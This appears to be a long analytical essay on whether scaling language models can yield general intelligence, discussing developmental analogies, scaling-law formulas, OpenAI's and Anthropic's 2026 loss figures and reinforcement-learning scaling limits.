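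Gopnik makes the same point with the folktale of stone soup, in a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation. Travelers claim they can make soup from stones alone, and the soup turns out well because villagers keep adding carrots, onions and chicken. In AI, the algorithms are the stones, and people supply the rest by writing the text, rating the answers and refining the prompts. Gopnik's July 2026 essay in The Humanist Review, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses this story along with two others, about a digital child and a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, gets out of control. Gopnik thinks people are wrong to tell the golem story about current AI.

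If she and her co-authors are right, scaling gives us a better library, not a more mature mind. They say scaling won't turn large models into agents, though they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't become one. One of them, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogs going feral. In *AI as social technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell call it a "category error" to expect large models to turn into agents with motives of their own.

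Tyler Cowen, the economist who interviewed Gopnik, objected that models can solve new problems, including economics problems he made up himself. Gopnik answered that the web is full of worked solutions and that a model can reuse the pattern of their steps. She also asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more. Cowen would have a stronger example now. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That solution wasn't in any library. Gopnik could still say that people supplied the methods, but human mathematicians also learn most of their methods from other people.

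The comparison with a library fits even less well once a model starts to act, because a library does nothing when a plan fails. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* describes agents as tracking how their actions change their environment, then updating their plans. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood writes about agents that decide to remember people and take notes on them, although they sometimes forget to, like the hero of the film *Memento*.

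Reinforcement learning also changes where a model's knowledge comes from. A model that tries to fix a software bug in a thousand ways learns from the test results as well as from what programmers have written. Shalizi partly allows for this, writing in a footnote that such training can deliberately move a model away from the patterns of its original text. Reinforcement learning also weakens the *Science* article's argument that models make things up because they have no conception of truth. A model rewarded only when its proof passes a checker is at least being trained to get proofs right.

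When asked at her talk what would change her mind, Gopnik described a system that explored the external world by itself and changed what it thought because of what it found. Current agents do some of this inside computers, so they are no longer much like a library. But they are not yet much like a two-year-old, because what they find out rarely lasts beyond the task unless they write it down or developers train on it.

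A thing can also be both a cultural technology and an agent. A history teacher gives students access to what thousands of past writers knew, but also has goals and changes the lesson when nobody understands it. Farrell and colleagues are right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but that doesn't show that models can't become agents.

### Do models develop the way children do?

Current systems fit the growth analogies in one respect, since simple abilities form before the complex ones that depend on them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives the example of the copying mechanism that Anthropic researchers found in transformers. This mechanism needs at least two components in different layers, or successive stages of the calculation. The earlier component develops first, and the later one then learns to use its output.

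The second step can be sudden. A study of 34 transformers found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, using the earlier part of a text lowered the loss by less than 0.15. Afterwards, doing so lowered the loss by about 0.4, whatever the size of the model.

This resembles the stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in children. A young child may think that a row of coins has more coins when you spread it out. Later the child understands that the number stays the same, and can build arithmetic on that. Like children, models also learn a new fact more easily if it relates to something they have already learned.

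Anything made of parts needs its simpler parts first. A house needs walls before a roof, for example, but it doesn't mature the way a child does. The order in which a network's parts develop is therefore weak evidence that training leads to general intelligence, as childhood does.

*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) compares whole abilities, and contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". Children start with what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic understanding of objects, actions, number, space and social relations. It appears so early that children can't have learned it through language. Language models learn from text first, and seem to lack some of this knowledge.

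Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark of twelve abilities, adapted from classic experiments with children. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did nearly as well as people at understanding intentions, which children don't manage before the age of six or seven. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three. (The paper also says that models generally do better on simple abilities than on complex ones, but this contradicts both its example and its main argument.)

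The older LaMDA results from Kosoy and colleagues show a similar reversal. LaMDA scored 3.74 out of 5 on a story about a character with a false belief, a test children typically start to pass at around four. It scored only 1.64 on keeping track of objects added or removed behind a curtain, which babies can do at five months. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the babies watched this happen while LaMDA read a description.

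The gear experiment is more informative because it varied the cause. LaMDA scored 3.42 when gear A made a machine work by pushing gear B, but 2.02 when the machine worked only if both gears pushed against each other. Children in the original study went by the evidence and accepted the unusual cause as readily as the common one. LaMDA seems to have relied partly on which causes are common in text.

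These results are for old models, and a 2026 system might do much better. They still add to the doubts about assigning a model an age, because GPT-4o had an ability typical of seven-year-olds but lacked one that some three-year-olds have.

None of this shows that training won't lead to general intelligence. Luo and colleagues accept that there may be more than one way to reach it. They also point out that Piaget and the philosopher Jerry Fodor both thought children move from stage to stage because their general power to represent the world increases, which sounds a lot like scaling. A model could gain abilities through a similar process but in a very different order from children.

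### Are the missing abilities late or absent?

Parents don't worry about a ten-month-old who can't walk, because nearly all children learn to walk soon afterwards. But when an AI model lacks an ability, that ability may come later or may never come.

The copying mechanism is a clear example of both an ability that a model can't learn and one that it learns late. A one-layer transformer can't build it, however long you train it, because the mechanism needs the output of one layer as the input of another. A two-layer model learns it, but only later in training. You might have concluded from early test scores alone that neither model would ever learn it. Here, adding a layer made the ability possible, so a larger model of the same design can sometimes do what a small one can't.

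Luo and colleagues report that scores on taking another person's perspective do not improve as models get larger. This could happen because the ability is absent, or because the models have not yet reached a sudden jump like the one in copying. A flat trend is evidence against the growth analogy, and the evidence is stronger when the trend covers a wider range of model sizes, but it can't rule out a later jump.

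Luo and colleagues prefer a more hopeful explanation than their results suggest. They don't think the transformer is incapable of core knowledge, and they propose teaching it that knowledge with large amounts of artificial training data based on experiments with children. If that works, the strict reading is wrong about this ability, because scaling up the existing method wouldn't have been enough. The broad reading would still hold, since it includes modest changes such as new training data.

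Whether an ability is late or absent depends on what you hold fixed. A model whose parameters never change after release may lack long-term memory, but developers who can change how the model learns may be only a few years from adding it.

### Does intelligence come in amounts?

Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models to students in different school grades depends on a similar idea.

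Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He draws on a 1997 paper by Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, who argued that the amounts of a quantity must have an order and that larger amounts must be made up of smaller ones. Length meets both requirements, since two one-meter sticks laid end to end measure two meters. IQ doesn't obviously meet the second, because a score only shows how far someone is from the average of a group. The scale also has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

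Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. But corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, so equal steps on the scale are not equal steps in hardness.

This is a serious problem for Altman's formula. Suppose four models use 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of resources, and all we know is that each is more intelligent than the one before:

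| Resources | Intelligence, scored one way | Intelligence, scored another way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10,000 |

Both sets of scores rank the models correctly. In the first set, intelligence is the logarithm of resources, as Altman says, but in the second it equals resources. Until someone explains what makes two increases in intelligence equal in size, we have no reason to prefer one set to the other.

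Altman also claims that the economic value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Combining this with the formula removes intelligence from the equation and leaves the claim that value eventually grows faster than the resources spent. That claim may be false, but it is clear enough that economists could test it in dollars without measuring intelligence.

The best argument for a single scale of intelligence comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that a child's results on different mental tests tended to be similar. Many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, called *g*. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan disputes it. He told Scientific American that high-school students who pass calculus today do something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, although they aren't necessarily more intelligent.

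Even if *g* exists, it describes how people differ from one another, and people have similar brains and childhoods. We can't assume that a model's abilities are correlated in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, a combination you would rarely find in a person.

The growth analogy could hold even if we can't assign amounts to intelligence. If each new model is at least as good as the last at everything, we can say that models are improving without saying by how much. But this doesn't tell us how far they are from general intelligence, or even whether they will reach it. Shalizi complains that people confuse a function that always increases with one that goes to infinity. For example, the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … gets larger with every term but never exceeds 1.

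Mukunda accepts that intelligence can increase but doubts that each increase will bring equally large results. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which employed some of the most brilliant physicists of the time, accounted for 4% of the cost of building the atomic bomb. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and much less where an experiment takes years, as in cancer research. This suggests that a system could be very intelligent and still take a long time to outperform people at work that depends on slow experiments, though it doesn't show that AI won't reach general intelligence.

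### What the counter-analogies assume

The counter-analogies depend on a single large assumption, that something specific stops current AI from becoming general intelligence, just as something specific stops an aircraft from reaching the moon.

| Counter-analogy | What stops the familiar thing | What would have to stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys climbing trees | Trees are only so tall | Programs can't acquire common sense |
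| Aircraft flying to the moon | Wings and jet engines need air | Current methods lack some principle that nobody has identified |
| Horses giving birth to locomotives | Foals inherit the bodies of horses | Machine learning can't get from correlations to causes |
| Card catalogs going feral | Catalogs can't act | Models can't become agents |

Everyone accepts the middle column, and we can explain it before anyone tries and fails. For example, an engineer can calculate how high an aircraft can fly from its design and the density of the air. The two sides disagree about the right-hand column. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to establish a barrier of this kind for AI with an impossibility theorem, but Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof.

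Changing one part of a system may also remove a barrier. In 1963 the X-15, a rocket-powered American aircraft, flew above 100 kilometers, where many people say space begins. You could say that this proved aircraft can reach space, or that the X-15 was really a rocket with wings. People will probably have the same argument about any future language model that can learn from experience.

The counter-analogies have one advantage over the growth analogies, because a critic who names the barrier is making a prediction. If machine learning can't identify causes, for example, models should keep failing at problems like the two-gear one, however large they become. The monkey and aircraft analogies are less useful because they don't predict where progress will stop.

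### What an analogy can support, and what needs measuring

One good comparison can refute a general rule. Any toddler is a counterexample to the claim that a system will never do what it can't do now, and a horse is a counterexample to the claim that anything that keeps improving must eventually become whatever we want. Analogies can also show that something is possible. Farrell and colleagues use the human brain this way when they concede that an artificial agent could exist.

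Comparisons also help researchers think of experiments. Kosoy and colleagues tested LaMDA on causal reasoning because psychologists had already tested children on it. The *Science* article's comparison of models with prices and other simplified summaries leads to the prediction that models will be least accurate in situations that were rare or missing in their training data.

But comparisons can't show how an ability changes with scale, which we need to know to judge whether a missing ability is only late. To study the ability to work out how a scene looks from another position, for example, researchers could train one design at several sizes on the same mix of data, then test each model on scenes it had never encountered. If scores rose with size, the ability was only late, as the strict reading predicts. If scores stayed flat, researchers could add the exercises that Luo and colleagues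 propose and test the models on new kinds of scene. Improvement on those scenes would favor the broad reading. If scores still didn't improve at any size, the critics would have good evidence of a barrier, at least for that ability and that design.

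## Does prediction error keep falling with scale?

Researchers have trained one design at many sizes and measured each model's prediction error on unseen text. The error fell with size regularly enough to fit a formula. Under the strict reading, scaling can produce general intelligence only if that formula holds at sizes nobody has tried. It could still do so under the broad and indirect readings if the formula failed, because they allow changes of method.

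### The formulas

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known scaling law in 2020:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*L* is the loss on unseen text, and *C* is the compute used for training. *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results, equal to the compute at which the loss would be 1. The formula assumes that developers divide the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found laws of the same form for model size alone (exponent 0.076) and for the amount of text alone (exponent 0.095).

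In a power law like this, multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Here, each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 11%. The trend held while compute grew more than ten-million-fold.

It can't hold forever, because the loss would eventually approach zero, and no predictor could be that good. After "The next guest to sign the register was", even an ideal predictor can only spread its probability over the likely names. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that allows for this:

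*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

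"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.81. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 14% to 16%.

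The formula also showed that developers had been dividing their compute badly between model size and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its training took nearly as much compute as Chinchilla's, yet the formula gives it a higher loss, 1.99. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow together, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests at a quarter of the size. The results of scaling therefore depend partly on how developers divide the added compute between the two.

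The constants were slightly wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a graph in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. The original margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500. The table compares the two fits.

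| | Published fit, Chinchilla's size | Published fit, ten times each | Corrected fit, Chinchilla's size | Corrected fit, ten times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The two fits give nearly the same prediction error for Chinchilla, but the published fit puts it 0.25 above the floor and the corrected fit only 0.16. A small mistake in fitting past results can therefore cause a large mistake in estimating how much further scaling can reduce prediction error.

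In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI nevertheless said it had used a scaling law to accurately forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code. It fitted the law to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. For loss, this is about the best evidence there is for the strict reading.

### A million times the compute

Under the 2020 law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so compute must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰.

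In his 2025 essay *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws that encouraged developers to spend so much describe extremely poor returns. The returns look better on graphs because the compute axis is usually logarithmic, so each step along it represents ten times as much compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* similarly argues that many people got excited about the compute models use while answering because they misread the charts.

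Optimists accept the arithmetic but think halving the loss is the wrong target. Hoffmann's formula puts the floor at 1.69, so nobody could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. Developers can only reduce the part above the floor, and in the example a hundred times the compute cut that part in half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Optimists also argue that small reductions matter a lot. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and the first model to produce a stream of new results in mathematics.

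Ord is right about the cost, and that 23% suggests the optimists are right about the value. The remaining question is how long developers can keep paying. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Cotra's example, a millionfold increase takes a little over six years. If algorithms stopped improving and compute alone grew threefold a year, the same increase would take more than twelve.

### What the developers have published

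For several years outsiders could only guess whether the loss was still falling, because the leading developers kept their figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published its figures for 13 models, each tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and the last column here converts them into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token.

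| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

These losses are lower than Chinchilla's mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary writing. They also reflect only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's loss.

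Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. METR has since estimated that the loss has been falling four to ten times faster than before, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI's loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at 0.156 a year, and more than three years at 0.022 a year.

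Neither scaling law predicts a speed-up like this from steadily growing compute, so something other than steady growth must have caused it at OpenAI. If compute grows tenfold every year, then under Hoffmann's formula the part of the loss above the floor halves about every two years. A loss 0.24 above the floor would fall by 0.12 in the first two years, 0.06 in the next two and 0.03 in the two after that.

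Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, followed with the company's own loss curve on December 4 to help developers agree on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. Techkoll reports that METR thinks it fell faster in 2026 too, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

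### Did pretraining stall?

By late 2024, many people were saying that scaling had hit a wall. OpenAI's figures show the flat stretch they were noticing, which lasted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, as *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out.

A flat stretch like that could mean that larger training runs had stopped lowering the loss, or that OpenAI wasn't completing and releasing larger runs. Only the first would contradict the scaling laws, which predict how the loss falls as training runs get larger.

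The evidence suggests that the apparent stall in loss reflects a lack of larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was larger than other models released around that time and had a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. So at least one larger run did lower the loss during the apparent stall. The loss of Anthropic's models also kept falling. OpenAI had less reason to pretrain new models because it had found a cheaper way to improve its products. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 was much more capable, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

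The stall also makes the later acceleration look larger. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 about three and a half years later, or roughly 0.043 a year. If the loss had fallen evenly over that period, the graph would show no acceleration. The average rate is twice what Cotra and Denain found before 2026 and about a quarter of what they found afterward.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

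**Larger runs.** GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a three-month run would use nearly 40 times the usual outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Whether that is enough to explain the lower loss depends on the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki listed this among the drawbacks of his own measure.

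The next table gives the effective compute needed for two reductions in loss. The first row uses the exponent from the 2020 law. The other rows assume, as in the Chinchilla example, that multiplying compute by 100 halves the part of the loss above the floor.

| Assumption | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, exponent of 0.05 | 37 times | 7 times |
| Floor at 0.3 | 7 times | 3 times |
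| Floor at 0.5 | 21 times | 8 times |
| Floor at 0.7 | About 4,000 times | Impossible |

If the floor is at 0.5 or lower, larger runs alone could account for all of OpenAI's progress since GPT-4. That would support the strict reading, but the calculation is rough because the exponents come from older models and mostly from ordinary text. It also doesn't explain the timing, since larger runs cause a sudden drop only if a company increases their size suddenly.

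**Better methods.** OpenAI changed its methods between 2023 and 2026, and some changes may have reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much public methods had improved. They trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year.

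GPT-4's training took roughly two million times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment, so the figures may not apply at that scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also think better designs helped mainly by making large runs possible, because training tends to break down in new ways as it grows. That would make the effects of methods and size hard to separate. If a design change lets a company use ten times as many processors, the resulting improvement could be attributed to either the design or the added processors.

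Improvement at a steady doubling a year wouldn't bend the curve in February 2026, however. For that, the new methods had to arrive together.

The jump may have come from a backlog of research and computing power. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that public information already explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its training problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and used computing power it had been unable to put into a successful run. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months.

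gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that other explanations should have to beat it. Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in another setting. If developers agreed to a limit on loss but kept doing research, they would accumulate unused methods, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

The backlog explanation fits the timing best. It also fits the difference between the companies, since Anthropic had no comparable stall and shows a less obvious break. If it is right, OpenAI's loss will soon fall more slowly, once the saved-up improvements are in use. If the loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, a backlog from 2024 will be a poor explanation.

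**Help from AI.** Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report, describes two cases in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with the pretraining research for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said the key insight came out of a discussion with Codex. Another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change.

These cases are believable, but they concern the end of the period. A model released in February 2026 finished training before then, so researchers must have chosen most of its methods in 2025. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents failed most of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. AI may have helped keep the loss falling through the autumn, but it probably didn't start the acceleration. Pachocki also describes the big effect as still to come, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

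METR's assessment of Anthropic found that help from AI was probably an important reason for the company's faster progress, but this doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI. The assessment also has critics. The blogger nostalgebraist asks in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still growing in late 2026, whether Anthropic's gains in capability came from large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in loss, because it comes after pretraining.

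Zvi Mowshowitz reports in Don't Worry About the Vase that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

The way software cuts text into tokens can distort comparisons of average loss between models. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 200. If the passage is cut into 250 tokens, the average loss is 0.80, but if it is cut into 200 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, even though the model is equally good in both cases. OpenAI switched to a larger set of tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Larger sets usually mean fewer and longer tokens, so without a correction the switch would have made later models look slightly worse than GPT-4, and part of the stall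 could be an illusion. The switch can't explain the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

The mix of training text could explain some of that drop. OpenAI tests its models on code, so a model trained on more code should score better on that test even if it is no better at predicting novels or medical records. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already objected in *Paloma* to reporting a single loss on pooled text, and built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code.

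Loss can also be misleading in more unusual cases. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur.

Still, the whole acceleration is unlikely to be an artifact. The improvement extends over several models, and Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have started falling faster. METR found no matching change in trend in two broad indices of capability, but those indices also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so they can't show whether the loss figures are wrong.

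### Data that would decide between them

The most useful missing graph would plot the same losses against training compute instead of release date. Raschka asked for it on the day OpenAI published its figures. If the models of 2026 lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger training runs explain the drop in loss. If they lie below it, OpenAI got a lower loss from the same compute, so better methods must explain part of the drop.

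The graph alone couldn't show whether people or AI agents found the methods, since both can find equally good ones. To establish that, OpenAI would have to say when its researchers first got each improvement to work in small experiments and how much an agent contributed.

| Explanation | What the data would show | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on one curve of loss against compute | Strict |
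| Better methods | New models lie below the old curve | Broad |
| Backlog | New models lie below the curve, and most of the improvements date from 2024 and 2025 | Broad |
| Help from AI | New models lie further and further below the curve, and agents contributed to most of the recent improvements | Indirect |
| Measurement | The drop shrinks or disappears on other kinds of text, or when OpenAI counts loss per character | None |

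A direct experiment would be better still. OpenAI could use its 2023 recipe to train models of several sizes on current hardware, then compare them with models of the same sizes trained with the new recipe. Small and medium runs would probably be enough, given how well OpenAI used them to forecast GPT-4's results. The company may already have done this, since developers routinely test a new method against the old one before using it in a large run.

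## How much of the progress comes from scale, and how much from new methods?

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) predict unseen code about equally well after pretraining alone. Yet GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. That 27-point gain is very large, since the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

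Anthropic has its own version of this index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report, gives its scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining than GPT-4o, has a clearly lower loss and scores 10 points higher. o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, so most of its gain must have come from something developers did after pretraining.

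### How a model learns to reason

That something was mainly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, combined with longer reasoning. In the version published by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, one round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions, say eight, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives a solution 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
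3. The program subtracts the group's average. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The training software makes every token in the right solutions slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely.

The model learns to reason without being shown how. If checking a result or dropping a failing approach tends to lead to right answers, the model does it more often. These habits take up tokens, so the solutions get longer. With this kind of training alone, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians.

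The method has two limitations. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every solution then scores the same as the average, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time. The method also provides little feedback, because a solution of 20,000 tokens gets a single right-or-wrong verdict, while in pretraining the model gets a correction for every token.

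To measure the gain from reasoning training, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's actual compute. Other tests and a pair of Claude models gave estimates between 1 and 100 times, centered on about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

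For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer reasoning, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Toby Ord analyzed the same pair and attributed most of the gain to longer reasoning. The split is partly arbitrary, because a model that has not learned to reason well can't make much use of extra tokens. It still matters for cost, because developers pay for training once but pay for longer reasoning every time the model is used.

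### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Pretraining loss follows a power law, which flattens slowly. Reinforcement learning seems to follow an S-shaped curve instead. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues showed this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for which they used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They fitted the formula

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

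*R* is the share of unseen problems the model solves after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and developers can choose between two recipes, both with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 hours. The second reaches its halfway point sooner, at 300 hours, but its ceiling is 50%.

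| Training time | Slow recipe, high ceiling | Fast recipe, low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 24% | 28% |
| 1,000 hours | 40% | 43% |
| 10,000 hours | 56% | 49% |
| 100,000 hours | 60% | 50% |

Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes do better early on but have a lower ceiling, so a developer who stopped a comparison at, say, 1,000 GPU-hours could pick the wrong one. They estimated each recipe's ceiling from the early part of its performance curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half.

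Many changes of method only made learning faster, but a few raised the ceiling on performance. Using more precise numbers in the last step of the network's calculation raised that ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Continuing the same reinforcement learning on the same model and problems therefore eventually stops improving the model. This counts against a narrow version of the strict reading, in which developers enlarge only this stage, but not against enlarging the base model, the set of problems and the training together.

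Ord's estimates of the cost are discouraging too. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he worked out that going from about 20% to 80% on the AIME took roughly 100 times as much inference-time compute, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He combined this with earlier estimates that compared inference with pretraining, and got the following increases for a gain as large as one generation of GPT models:

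| What developers increase | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100 times |
| Inference-time compute | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 1,000,000 times |

Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning used so little of the training budget. If its share is 0.01%, a hundredfold increase raises it to about 1%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total training cost 5.5 times as high.

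Ord had to read these slopes from charts of one company's results on one test, with no numbers on the compute axis. The estimates also assume that the method stays the same, but it has changed. Astra, for example, outperformed its predecessor at computer use while taking about half as long per task. Still, if he is even roughly right, the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning that required little extra compute came in 2024 and 2025, and it would make sense that OpenAI went back to improving its pretraining in 2026.

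### Does the training add abilities?

Jakub Pachocki's view that later methods mostly harness what pretraining produced has some experimental support. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did much better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models usually solved more problems when given hundreds.

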